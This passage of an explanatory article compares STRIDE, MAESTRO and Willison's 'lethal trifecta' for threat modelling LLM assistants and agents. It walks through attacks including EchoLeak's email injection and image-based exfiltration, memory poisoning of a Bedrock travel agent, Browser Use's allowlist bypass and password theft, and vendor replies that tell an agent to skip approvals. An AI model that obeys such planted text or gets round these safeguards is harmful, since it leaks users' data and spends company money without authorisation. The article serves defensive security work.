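The team also has to put the trust boundaries in the right place. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE-per-element to a health assistant with eight trust zones. It treats every flow between zones as a potential attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. This saves a lot of work, but a team using this method could miss EchoLeak. The outsider's email arrives in the company's own mailbox, which the team might well put in the same zone as Copilot. The team would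 then not examine the flow from mailbox to model, where the outsider's text starts to act as an instruction. To prevent this, the team should base its trust in a text on who wrote it, regardless of where the company stores it.

Limiting the analysis to the AI components carries a similar risk. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* analyses a real business system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The system's diagram has 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows, so STRIDE-per-element requires at least 4 + 60 + 21 + 81 = 166 checks. The study covered only four AI-aided processes and the flows directly into and out of them, which takes about a third as many checks. An analysis of Copilot limited in the same way would stop at the answer and miss the browser's request, because the browser contains no language model.

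An easier way to limit the work is to list where outsiders' text can enter and how data can leave, then trace each combination. If text can enter through emails, shared files and guests' chat messages, and data can leave through links and images, there are 3 × 2 = 6 paths. Tracing them is manageable when the assistant works in a fixed order, but much harder when the model chooses its own sequence of tools.

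*ASTRIDE* (2025) instead adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which includes prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and subversion of the model's reasoning. It argues that traditional frameworks don't capture such attacks effectively. The new category would help a team that has never heard of prompt injection, because they would come across the term during the review. But a team that still worked component by component could mark the category as covered because a classifier screens incoming emails, even though that classifier was the first of Microsoft's safeguards to fail.

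### The same assistant in MAESTRO's layers

A team using MAESTRO gets better hints from the start. Three of its layers describe parts of the EchoLeak path, and for each of those layers, Copilot had a safeguard that a team could have credited to it.

| Layer | What a team would find | Safeguard in place |
|---|---|---|
| L2 Data operations | Malicious data in the retrieval process: an outsider's email among internal documents | The classifier for prompt injections |
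| L3 Agent frameworks | Harmful input that the framework fails to check, and an answer built from it | Removal of outside links from answers |
| L7 Agent ecosystem | Manipulation of the assistant's goals, at the point where its answers reach the user | The browser's list of approved image addresses |

Huang's L6 entry on evading AI security agents also describes what happened to the classifier, if a team counts a classifier as an agent.

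Yet a team that checks each layer separately can miss EchoLeak, just as a team that checks each component separately can. It would record a threat and a safeguard in each row and conclude that the assistant is adequately protected. The separate rows don't show that an email that gets past the first safeguard can produce an answer that gets past the other two.

Schneider's own use of the layers shows how this can happen. He assigns a related attack, planting a document in a company's knowledge base, to L2 and L3. He then suggests checking L5 for records of where each retrieved passage came from, and L6 for compliance. He does not include L7, where the answer reaches the user. He does recommend checking answers for outside links, but he identifies that check by working through the attack step by step, and he uses MAESTRO afterwards to see whether he has overlooked part of the system.

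MAESTRO does include a step for finding threats that cross layers, which STRIDE-per-element lacks. One of Huang's five cross-layer headings, data leakage, fits EchoLeak well because information from L2 becomes visible through L7. But the heading doesn't explain how to find such a leak. A team could take it to be about access rights and correctly answer that Copilot retrieves only what the employee herself may see. To find the attack, the team would have to trace the email from L2 through the model in L1 and the framework in L3 to the display in L7, just as it would follow the flows in a STRIDE diagram. MAESTRO's advantage on this system is that it makes this tracing a planned step, but a team short of time loses that advantage if it stops after listing the threats in each layer.

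### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A much shorter check would also have flagged Copilot. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one system:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker can get in front of the model;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry stolen data.

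Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from a system with all three capabilities, because prompt injection can make the model use its access against its user. Schneider recommends applying the check to each type of session, because the same assistant may have all three capabilities in one task and only two in another.

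Copilot had the first two, since it read internal files and strangers' emails. The third is easier to overlook. A team checking Copilot's tools would have found none that could send an email, and might have answered no. But Willison's examples of how data can leave include loading an image and offering a link for the user to click, and EchoLeak used an image. The third question therefore has to cover everything the assistant's answer can trigger, including what the browser does automatically.

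The travel assistant from the previous section needs the same check. It reads private data in the profiles and untrusted content in the vendors' descriptions of themselves. If its answers appear as plain text, it has no obvious way to send data out. If a developer later lets answers include pictures of hotels from outside websites, the assistant will have all three capabilities, even though its data store, model and access rights are unchanged.

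The remedy for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is to remove one of them. Private data is usually the reason for having the assistant, so the choice is usually between the other two. Reddy and Gujral suggest restricting the untrusted content by having Copilot answer from internal sources by default and read outside emails only when the employee asks for them. That would protect an employee who asks about an internal project, but not one who asks for a summary of this week's mail. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, because removing it reduces the assistant's usefulness the least.

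Later cases show that closing it completely is difficult. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection of such cases, Willison describes a flaw in Salesforce's AI agent from September 2025. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, so researchers bought that domain and received the data. In May 2026, he reported a leak in Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft product. The agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could load outside images and leak data through their addresses. Both leaks used image loading, as EchoLeak had.

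Makers of AI systems also try to stop the injection itself. In 2025, Willison dismissed filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. More recent results are much better. In August 2026, Anthropic published an outside firm's test of its coding assistant, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its newest models. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies the defence and invents a new scenario, as Aim Labs did with Microsoft's classifier.

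Willison's check takes a few minutes and requires no categories or layers, but it covers only data theft. An outsider's email could also lead Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank account for a supplier. No private data leaves, so blocking every route by which data could leave would not help. The threat belongs under tampering in STRIDE and L2 in MAESTRO, and the remedy is to show the employee that the account number came from an outsider's email.

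## The travel assistant once it can book through outside services

The second version of Bishop Fox's travel assistant is an agent that can spend the company's money, buying tickets through the vendors' own services. When an employee asks for a trip, a language model from an outside supplier selects which records to read, which vendors to query and what to book. Besides the travel profiles and the list of preferred vendors, the agent reads the company's travel policies and uses its approval workflow. In the example request, an employee asks for the cheapest flights between San Francisco and San Jose for John Smith, from 20 to 24 January.

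The agent has all three capabilities in Willison's check, since it reads private profiles, takes in text from vendors and sends requests to them. Bishop Fox recommends MAESTRO for this version and gives a threat, a scenario and a control for each layer, with two threats for L7.

### Overload, planted text and a malicious library (L1 to L3)

The L1 threat is overload. The company provides enough computing capacity for its developers, but the agent becomes unusable when the whole staff starts sending requests. Under "Mitigation", Bishop Fox describes a second version of the threat, in which attackers use up the capacity and increase the company's costs, but gives no control. Controls would include a load test before launch, a limit on requests per employee and a cap on spending. The choice of layer is also debatable, because Huang lists denial of service under four layers, none of them L1.

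For L2, Bishop Fox chooses memory poisoning, in which an attacker alters what the agent remembers to change its preferences or behaviour. In the scenario, someone inserts text into a vendor's file or a company policy. The agent then treats Vendor A as the company's preferred vendor, or acts as if a manager had approved an unapproved trip. Because the false information is in a document, correcting the document removes it, unless the agent has already stored what it read.

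Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an attack through stored text in October 2025. It used Amazon's Bedrock Agents to build a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each conversation, a model wrote a summary, which Bedrock added to the assistant's instructions in later conversations. The researchers had a user give the assistant the address of a web page that an attacker had prepared. The assistant answered normally, but instructions from the page ended up in the summary. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server. Taking down the web page between the two conversations would not have prevented this, because the summary was already stored. Developers can configure Bedrock to keep these summaries for up to a year.

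The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The researchers used one model and left Amazon's protective filters off. Amazon replied that its filter against prompt attacks is effective. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, though it also recommends a filter that Palo Alto Networks sells.

Companies do try to get recommended this way. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicks one, the instructions tell the user's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were attempts, and assistants may have ignored many of them, but the companies had the same aim as Vendor A.

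Bishop Fox recommends sanitising and validating all data from external sources and using read-only memory for critical configuration files. Read-only memory prevents the agent from rewriting a policy, but it does not help if a vendor puts false text in its own file. Sanitising text has the same weakness that the NCSC sees in filters. A purchase is safer if it does not depend on the agent's memory. At booking, ordinary code can check whether the vendor is on the approved list and whether the trip has been approved. Planted text could still influence which approved vendor the agent chooses, but it could not add a vendor or an approval.

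The L3 threat is a malicious, unsuitable or unsupported model or software library. In the scenario, the agent depends on an open-source library to interpret requests, fetch profiles and query vendors. An attacker who compromises the library can run code on the agent's server. Bishop Fox recommends scanning the libraries regularly for vulnerabilities and using signed models from reputable sources. An ordinary booking program faces the same threat. But a clean scan does not rule out threats in the other layers, because the usual code scanners cannot detect prompt injection chains, according to a Cloud Security Alliance post about its author's own tool.

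### Stolen keys, leaked data and excess rights (L4 to L6)

In the L4 scenario, an attacker breaks into the cloud machine that runs the agent and finds the keys that identify the agent to vendors. The attacker can then use them to buy flights directly, bypassing the agent's instructions, price limits and approval steps. A manipulated agent, by contrast, may still have to pass an approval check.

Bishop Fox recommends keeping keys in a secrets management service, never writing them into the code, and hardening the machines. These measures protect the keys from someone who only obtains the code, but do less against the attacker in the scenario, who controls the agent's machine and can often request the keys just as the agent does. The company could instead give the keys to a small booking service that runs on another machine and checks the approval record before each purchase. An attacker on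 the agent's machine could then book only approved trips. A spending cap agreed with each vendor would limit the loss if someone still stole the keys.

The L5 threat is that the agent leaks confidential employee or company data in a request to a vendor during a normal search for the best price. The recommended controls are filtering outgoing data, banning the use of certain fields, and monitoring the logs. Scanning outgoing data is awkward here because a vendor needs some personal data, such as the passenger's name. But a price search needs only the route, the dates and the number of travellers. Ordinary code can build the search request from those fields and add the name when the agent buys the ticket.

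For L6, Bishop Fox describes an agent with more rights than it needs, which could change employees' flight preferences or approvals. The control is least privilege, which lets the agent read the files it needs and write only where a defined process requires it. In the approval workflow, the agent should be able to submit a request but not change its status. This limit also reduces the harm from planted text in L2 and manipulated replies in L7, though not from stolen vendor keys, so it belongs early in the team's plan.

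### Misread requests and manipulated replies (L7)

The agent can also do harm without an attack. It may take "cheapest" so literally that it ignores company standards. Bishop Fox adds that it may book for the wrong employee, choose cities outside the United States, or pick the right day in a later year because those flights cost less. The mistake about cities is quite likely with the example request, because San Francisco and San Jose in California are only about 50 miles apart and an agent looking for a flight may settle on San José in Costa Rica.

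Bishop Fox proposes firm limits, such as a maximum of $250 per flight and approved vendors only. It also proposes a requirement to clarify ambiguous requests with an employee number or a year. The agent chose the wrong year because it was cheaper, so that booking would pass a price limit more easily than the right one. An employee number, airport codes and full dates would prevent all three mistakes, especially if the employee has to confirm them before the purchase. Software other than the model has to enforce the limits, as with the lookup assistant's access rules.

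Huang's L7 list would not have led a team to these mistakes. Its entry on goals covers attackers who manipulate an agent's goals. The single-agent guide in agentic-threat-modeling comes closer because it has teams examine the effect of invented answers when no second agent checks them. A team following the guide might find a misread date, although that is not quite an invented answer. The surest way to find one is to take a concrete request and ask how the agent could get each word wrong, which a team can do with any method.

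The other L7 threat is a vendor's reply that contains instructions. Bishop Fox's example is a JSON reply containing an instruction to ignore the approval steps. A vendor could also persuade the agent that a more expensive flight is the cheapest. The recommended control is to strictly validate inputs and outputs and sanitise the data before it reaches the model.

A validation program that checks only whether the reply is valid JSON will let the attack through, because a field for fare conditions can hold any sentence. A stricter program passes the model only the price, the times and the flight number, each in its expected form, and shows the fare conditions directly to the employee. Even then, a dishonest vendor can state a false price, which the company can catch by comparing it with the amount the vendor is about to charge.

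### The same system in 66 checks

For a fair comparison, a STRIDE team should look at the same system. Its diagram has one process (the agent), three outside parties (the employee, the vendors' services and the model supplier) and four data stores (approvals, policies, profiles and preferred vendors). The agent exchanges a request and a reply with each of the other seven elements, which makes fourteen data flows. STRIDE-per-element therefore gives 6 checks for the process, 6 for the outside parties, 12 for the data stores and 42 for the flows, a total of 66.

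At five minutes each, these would take five and a half hours. Huang's lists have fifty entries, and so does Bishop Fox's reprint, which adds denial of service to L1 and drops model extraction from L2. At the same pace, fifty entries would take a little over four hours, and a company without AI security agents could skip the seven in L6. Working through the lists therefore takes no longer than STRIDE. Agentic Threat Modeling's ten-phase process takes longer, partly because it also covers business context and checks of the code. Its decision tree requires at least the standard analysis of one to two days here, because the agent connects to partners' services.

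Flows account for 42 of the 66 checks, and the agent, where most of the new danger lies, for only six. A team in a hurry will group the checks on flows, but it first has to ask what each flow carries. Encrypted connections on which both ends prove their identity seem to cover the 28 checks for tampering and information disclosure on all fourteen flows. Those checks include two of Bishop Fox's threats, the vendor's hostile reply and the request with too much personal data, but encryption stops neither, as with EchoLeak.

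The table compares the eight threats with the 66 checks and with Huang's original lists.

| Threat, with Bishop Fox's layer | Nearest entry in Huang's lists | Does STRIDE reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing capacity (L1) | Denial of service, under L2 to L5 | Yes: denial of service against the agent |
| Planted text in files or memory (L2) | Malicious data in retrieval; no entry names an agent's memory | Only if the analyst knows the attack |
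| Malicious library (L3) | Compromised framework components | Yes: tampering with the agent |
| Stolen vendor keys (L4) | Agent identity attacks, under L7 | Yes: information disclosure from the agent, then spoofing of the agent |
| Too much personal data in a request (L5) | Data leakage, across layers | Yes: information disclosure on the flow to the vendor, if the team asks what it carries |
| Right to change approvals (L6) | Privilege escalation, across layers | Yes: elevation of privilege in the agent |
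| Instructions in a vendor's reply (L7) | Manipulation of an agent's goals or tools | Only if the analyst knows the attack |
| Wrong person, city or year (L7) | None | No |

A team using STRIDE can find five of the eight threats without special knowledge. That count is probably too high, because a threat is easier to match to a check once someone has described it. For planted text, STRIDE prompts the team to consider unauthorised changes to the policy store, but not a vendor who has permission to write his own entry or an agent that writes the false memory itself.

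MAESTRO reduces but does not remove the need for prior knowledge. The middle column of the table shows that Bishop Fox's consultants used some of their own knowledge.

STRIDE also leads to threats missing from Bishop Fox's eight. Two also applied to the lookup assistant: an employee could use a colleague's login, and profile data goes to the model supplier. The repudiation check covers an employee who denies asking for an expensive flight, which matters more now that the company has to pay for it. Huang's L7 list includes repudiation only by agents. None of these threats requires knowledge of AI attacks.

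### One flaw in several layers

The two methods also differ in how precisely they locate a threat. In the walk-through, Bishop Fox puts excess privilege in L6. Later in the same article, it gives the agent write access to the approval database and calls the agent's excessive permissions an L4 issue. Both choices have some basis, because Huang's description of L6 is broad enough to cover permissions but his list for that layer is not. A team will therefore put excess privilege in L6 if it follows the description, but in another layer if it follows the list.

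Two pairs of headings in Bishop Fox's walk-through appear to have been swapped by mistake, which adds to the confusion. L4 is headed "Tool/Plugin Misuse" but describes a compromised machine, while L6 is headed "Infrastructure & Deployment" but describes an agent misusing its tools. Similarly, L3 is headed "Execution Logic and Workflow Control" but introduces a malicious library, while L7 is headed "Ecosystem & Supply Chain" but introduces misread requests and skipped approvals.

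Comparison with Agentic Threat Modeling's playbook shows that the problem is not limited to one article.

| Flaw | Bishop Fox | Agentic Threat Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has excess rights | L6, later L4 | L4, L6 and cross-layer as "privilege compromise"; L3 and cross-layer as "excessive agency" |
| Poor protection of vendor keys | L4 | L6 |
| Instruction in a vendor's reply | L7 | L3 |
| Too little computing capacity | L1 | L4 and cross-layer |

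Suppose two teams examine the travel agent separately. One puts the excess rights in L4 and the poorly protected keys in L6, and the other does the reverse. Each reports one threat in L4 and one in L6, so a manager who compares the totals will think they agree on every layer. If she merges the reports by layer, she may treat the two L4 threats as duplicates, drop one and lose a real flaw. If the teams had assigned the layers differently, the same two findings could have produced totals that seem to conflict. Totals per layer therefore don't reliably show whether two teams found the same things, or whether a system has improved since last year.

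Analysts can reasonably place a threat in several layers. Agentic Threat Modeling tells them to consider each threat in every layer where it is relevant. Doing so for the right to change approvals produces several useful controls. In L3, developers can remove the approval-changing function from the agent's tools. In L4, administrators can restrict the agent's database account, and in L6 the company can require a manager's decision for every approval. A team that records the threat in only one layer may add only one of these controls.

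To compare results, the teams should describe the flaw itself, for example "the agent's account can write to the approval database", and name the component and the control. It also helps to have a written rule for assigning layers, such as the one in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for agents. Threat numbers are only partly useful, because the playbook takes T1 to T15 from OWASP, but according to its MAESTRO start page, the numbers from T16 onwards are its own and may differ from later OWASP lists.

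STRIDE's categories are ambiguous too. Bishop Fox classifies write access to the approval database as tampering, although its first example treats excess access as elevation of privilege. But STRIDE-per-element also records where in the diagram the threat occurs, so two teams with the same diagram may disagree about the category and still see that they both mean the agent's access to the approval database.

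### The agent's place in the diagram

That advantage depends on the team drawing the agent correctly, which is difficult. Bishop Fox bases its objection to STRIDE on the roles an agent can play, and the travel agent plays all of them. It is a process when it compares prices, a data store when it remembers an employee's preferences, and a data flow when it carries details from her profile to a vendor. When it requests an approval or buys a ticket, it is an actor, as a human travel clerk would be.

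The objection is weaker than it seems because a process already has all six categories in STRIDE-per-element, so also drawing the agent as a store, flow or outside party adds no new ones. But doing so does change which threats people think of. "Tampering with a process" suggests altered code, whereas "tampering with a store" suggests altered contents, which leads people to consider memory poisoning.

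A team can deal with this by drawing the roles separately. The 66-check diagram has no store for the agent's memory. Adding one, with a flow in each direction, brings 9 more checks (3 for the store and 6 for the flows), for a total of 75. The new checks include who can change the memory and whether the agent could store text from a vendor there.

The agent's role as an actor requires a second diagram. Hernan and colleagues showed salespeople's laptops as outside parties in their diagram, but added that a complete model would also look from the laptops' side and show the server as an outside party. The company can likewise draw a diagram from the side of its approval workflow, with the agent as an outside party. The team then has to ask whether the agent could pose as a manager and whether the records distinguish its requests from an employee's.

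The second diagram also helps with trust boundaries. The agentic-threat-modeling guide draws five for a single agent, between the agent and its users, tools, data, outside services and infrastructure. Because the agent is on one side of all five, a vendor's text that crosses one boundary can influence what the agent sends across another. Bishop Fox notes that the same agent may be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially hostile outsider to another. The approval workflow should therefore treat every request from the agent as if a vendor could have written it.

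## A browsing agent and a network-monitoring agent tested by attack

Bishop Fox's travel agent is hypothetical, so nobody can attack it to check whether its eight threats are real faults. Two papers from 2025 come closer to a test because each reports both a MAESTRO model of a working agent and attacks on that agent. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, studied an agent that operates a web browser. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, studied one that monitors a computer network for attacks.

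A successful attack shows that a fault is real, but not that the team discovered it by working through a threat modelling method's questions. The team may have already known about the fault and used the method only to classify it. Classifying faults helps with assigning repairs, but a company choosing between STRIDE and MAESTRO mainly wants to know which will help it find more of them.

### Browser Use in seven layers

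Mudryi and colleagues chose Browser Use, a program that lets a language model operate a web browser. The model reads a page, decides what to do, clicks or types, and then reads the resulting page. Browser Use was popular and had the best score on a common test of such agents, completing 89.1% of the tasks. It was also open source, unlike OpenAI's Operator and most other competitors.

They set STRIDE aside, saying that threat modelling based on it has traditionally dealt with attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. This is an odd description of a method that dates from 1999, but it fits the paper they cite, which applied STRIDE to machine learning systems. They then assigned the parts of a browsing agent to MAESTRO's layers and listed 32 threats, rating the severity of each by its likelihood and impact.

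| Layer | Parts of a browsing agent | Threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation models | The language model; the model that reads screenshots | 5 |
| L2 Data operations | Page text and code, screenshots, cookies, stored extracts of pages | 5 |
| L3 Agent frameworks | Prompt templates, the loop of reading and acting, the list of tools | 5 |
| L4 Deployment and infrastructure | Browsers, containers, sandboxes, network proxies | 5 |
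| L5 Evaluation and observability | Logs of actions, performance data, saved screenshots | 3 |
| L6 Security and compliance | Stored passwords, lists of allowed sites, content filters | 3 |
| L7 Agent ecosystem | Other agents, message protocols, shared knowledge | 6 |

Their cross-layer analysis follows a malicious string from a web page (L2) or another agent (L7). The string changes the model's planned actions (L1), which the framework turns into tool calls (L3) and the browser carries out (L4). The attacker can then falsify the logs or flood them with irrelevant entries (L5), steal cookies and keys (L6), and pass false information to other agents (L7). Because this path runs through every layer, it reveals little about where a particular agent is weak.

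### A forbidden site and a stolen password

Browser Use lets its user list the websites that the agent may visit, and it checked each address against that list before opening it. A web address can contain a username in front of the site's name, and the program could read the username as the site's name. An attacker could therefore put an allowed site's name there and send the agent somewhere else, including to services on an internal network.

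The developers fixed this flaw, numbered CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45. Mudryi and colleagues scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 4.0 (medium).

The other attack stole passwords. Browser Use tries to hide passwords from the language model by giving it placeholders. When the model chooses an action that contains a placeholder, the program fills in the real value. Mudryi and colleagues put instructions on a web page that the agent had to read for its task. The instructions replaced that task with collecting the placeholders and submitting them to a site the researchers controlled. The program would then fill in the real passwords.

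They rated this flaw 8.8 (high) and blamed the way the program built its prompts, with text from the page at the end. According to earlier research, models give more weight to the end of a prompt than to the middle. They also found no sign that the program connected its handling of passwords with its list of allowed sites. A rule that releases each password only to the site it belongs to would have blocked this theft even after a successful injection.

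The demonstration used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the paper gives no success rate. The demonstration ran without a list of allowed sites, so it did not need the username trick. If the user had set such a list, an attacker would probably have needed both flaws.

### How the researchers came to the two flaws

The researchers found the username flaw during a "manual source code review", according to OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The entry appeared on 5 May 2025, two weeks before the date on the paper. The paper's assessment of Browser Use does not mention MAESTRO.

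Mudryi and colleagues don't include the flaw among their 32 threats either, even though they place lists of allowed sites in L6. Their threats for L6 are theft of stored passwords and evasion of content filters and limits on the number of requests. A team working through that layer might well have gone on to ask how someone could evade the list of allowed sites. But Mudryi and colleagues already had this kind of bypass in mind before they worked through the layers, because they mention it earlier as a reason for choosing MAESTRO.

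The password theft does match an entry in the threat model. Under L1, prompt injection is rated "critical", and the example is an agent that gives up a stored password. But credential theft is also one of the reasons given for choosing MAESTRO, so this too looks like labelling a threat that was already known. Another team could still use the entry to check how its own agent handles passwords.

The defences are not organised by layer. Mudryi and colleagues divide them into those that keep an attacker out and those that limit the damage afterwards:

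- To keep attackers out, developers can mark off or paraphrase untrusted text, screen it with a second model, or separate the part of the agent that plans from the part that reads web pages. They can also add fixed rules that block certain actions.
- To limit the damage, they can clear the agent's memory after a suspected attack, stop private data from flowing to outside addresses, slow down unusual series of actions, or switch the agent to a restricted mode.

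The evidence for these defences comes from other researchers' tests. In one, a detector reduced successful attacks from about 25% to 8%. In another, separating the planner from untrusted content reduced them to zero. Mudryi and colleagues did not test any defence on Browser Use. They also left the security of the agent's tools to ordinary practices such as code review, which they called beyond the scope of their research. However, they had found the username flaw by reviewing the code of those tools.

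### A network monitor with too much traffic and a false history

Zambare and colleagues built their own agent, which records network traffic, measures its speed and delays, and looks for signs of an attack. A language model interprets the results and suggests responses, which an administrator can follow on a dashboard. The researchers listed ten threats to this agent, assigned them to MAESTRO's layers and tested two of the threats.

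To test overload, the researchers replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack five times at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but under load the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere the paper reports a roughly 13-fold increase, which would mean an interval of over 90 seconds. The smaller figure is more plausible because it appears in the detailed account of the test.

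The other test changed the agent's memory, a file of past attacks that a tuning module uses to decide how long to record traffic when something looks unusual. With an accurate or empty history, the module chose a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds. After the researchers added 20 invented high-severity attacks by hand, it recorded for much longer, although the paper doesn't state how long. The resulting file was so large that it slowed detection and used up processing power and memory.

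### A score that the test contradicts

The paper ranks the ten threats with the formula

*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*

where *P* is the likelihood of the threat, *I* its impact and *E* how easily an attacker can exploit it. Each is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). Overload gets the top value on all three, so its score is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, the highest of the ten. Knowledge base poisoning, the threat under which the authors file the false history, gets 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, which is joint lowest.

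An *E* of 1 means that the attack is hard to carry out, but after the experiment Zambare and colleagues call it "low-effort" and "high-impact". Changing *E* to 3 would have raised the score from 9 to 27, the same as overload, but they left it unchanged. Either value of *E* could be right, because writing 20 entries to a file takes little effort for someone who already has access to it and a lot for someone who first has to break into the machine. Anyone scoring the attack should therefore state what access they assume the attacker has.

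The choice of label also affects the score. Manipulation of memory and context, another of the ten threats, scores 12. The paper's example of it is an altered history of alerts, so this label fits the experiment at least as well as knowledge base poisoning does. One table puts memory manipulation mainly in L1 and another puts it in L3, and the layers for three more threats differ between the two tables in the same way. A rule like the one in *Beyond the Mandate*, which reserves L1 for threats that depend on the model's behaviour, would prevent some of these inconsistencies.

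Zambare and colleagues recommend controls for every layer. The most relevant to their attacks are isolating the agent's memory (L2), checking its plans before it acts (L3) and limiting the rate of requests (L4). They also suggest restoring an earlier, safe state after an attack. They did not repeat either attack with these controls in place.

### What a STRIDE team would have asked

Zambare and colleagues, like Huang, consider STRIDE inadequate for agents, partly because it treats a system's architecture as static. Neither of their attacks supports this criticism, since both fit STRIDE's original categories.

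| Fault | Place in the authors' MAESTRO model | STRIDE check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden site passes for an allowed one | Not listed; the control belongs to L6 | Spoofing of a website |
| Web page makes the agent hand over passwords | L1, prompt injection | Information disclosure on the flow from browser to website |
| Flood of traffic slows the monitor | L4, resource exhaustion | Denial of service against the monitor |
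| False entries in the attack history | L2, knowledge base poisoning | Tampering with a data store |

The spoofing check closely fits the username flaw, which is almost the same as Shostack's microsoft.com example. To anticipate the password theft, a team would have to ask who receives the data, as with EchoLeak, and know enough about prompt injection to see how a web page could cause the leak.

Much of this success is due to the kind of fault, since three of the four would also occur in conventional software. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat modelling methods, lists complete coverage of conventional components among STRIDE's strengths. An ordinary browser script could misread the same address, and an ordinary monitoring program could slow down under the same flood. The same false entries would also mislead the monitoring program if it had a fixed rule to record for longer after serious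 attacks.

As with the travel agent's threats, though, matching the faults to STRIDE categories is easy once the faults are known, so this is labelling too. A real STRIDE team might have missed the false history, because Zambare and colleagues describe their agent as seven modules, which don't include the history file or the tuning module. A team that drew only those seven would have had no data store to check for tampering. It would have had to ask how the agent decides how long to record to discover the file.

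The experiment's most interesting result is that false entries in the history file can overload the whole agent, and checking the file alone would not have revealed this either. MAESTRO's cross-layer step is meant to reveal such effects, but Zambare and colleagues list only L1 and L3 as the other layers that knowledge base poisoning affects, and they place overload in L4. They discovered the connection by running the attack. A team could also have discovered it on paper by following the file's influence from the tuning module to the recording and then to the detector.

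### Evidence from 2026

Each paper reports tests on one agent, and neither includes a STRIDE analysis of the same agent by a second team for comparison. Zambare and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their tests confirm MAESTRO's value. They also cite a study as evidence that MAESTRO is highly effective, but it dates from 2021, four years before Huang published the method.

The password theft is the result most likely to be out of date, because newer models have replaced GPT-4o and attackers have changed their methods. For this reason, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of software that detects prompt injection in browsing agents, records when each attack appeared in real use. The username flaw did not depend on the model, so a better model would not have removed it.

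Later research on memory poisoning makes the history attack look more serious. Zambare and colleagues edited the file directly, whereas *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests what happens when an agent takes in poisoned information and stores it itself. In its tests, a single poisoned observation could change an agent's behaviour in later sessions, although the effect varied considerably between memory systems. *NetMoniAI* (Zambare, Thanikella and colleagues, 2025) describes a related monitoring system that the Texas Tech group has released as open source, so other researchers could try both attacks on it.

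*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), by Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, is the closest successor to the two papers. They used MAESTRO to study agents that write a whole program to call their tools instead of calling them one at a time. They describe 16 classes of attack and report testing attacks on several models. In one class, the attacker exploits error messages. When a program fails, the agent reads the error message and rewrites the code, so an attacker who controls the message can influence the new code. Felendler and colleagues place the handling of these messages in L5. A team that asked in L5 who can write the messages the agent reads could find this threat without having heard of the attack. But Felendler and colleagues organise their attacks by the stage at which they occur and also map them to layers, so it is unclear whether they found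 any of the attacks by using the layers.

In a Cloud Security Alliance post from February 2026, Huang and Steven Leath describe a code scanner called TITO that is supposed to treat MAESTRO's layers "not as labels, but as execution context". It looks for the layer where a behaviour starts and traces where it leads. In a sample agent with 169 data flows, it reported nine threats, including a route from a user's message through the model to commands on the host machine. That route is more useful than a layer number, but the scanner found it by tracing data flows, which a STRIDE team can also do. The post doesn't report any attempt to exploit the nine threats.

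Such attempts matter because a documented threat has not necessarily been demonstrated, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out. That review kept only 22 studies that had tried a concrete attack on an agent, described it adequately and published material others could use to reproduce it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) addresses another gap in the two papers, the effect of the controls. Its method starts from what the owner stands to lose and uses attack trees, diagrams of the different ways an attacker could cause each loss. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues applied it to a personal assistant and estimated how much network restrictions and narrower access rights would reduce the risk after a successful injection.

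A team can collect its own evidence on whether a framework helps find threats or only labels them by adding an origin column to its threat register, the list in which it records each threat once. The entry for the username flaw would be "code review", and others might be "L5 list", "tampering check" or "knew the attack already". The team should fill in the column when it first records a threat, before anyone tests the system, because afterwards almost any fault will seem to follow from one of the layers or categories.

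## A coding assistant that uses other people's tools

Some AI assistants depend on tools that their users did not write and do not control. Schneider analyses a developer's assistant that connects to a company's code repositories, its build system (the software that tests code and turns it into a running program) and its cloud accounts. The assistant can read code, start builds and deploy new versions, so an attacker who steals the assistant's credentials could plant malicious code in the company's products.

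### How the assistant learns what a tool does

The assistant reaches these systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that a model without tools can only suggest steps, which the user carries out one by one. With MCP, the model can carry out the steps itself through servers, which are programs that each offer one or more tools. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the protocol, reports that hundreds of servers were available by early 2026.

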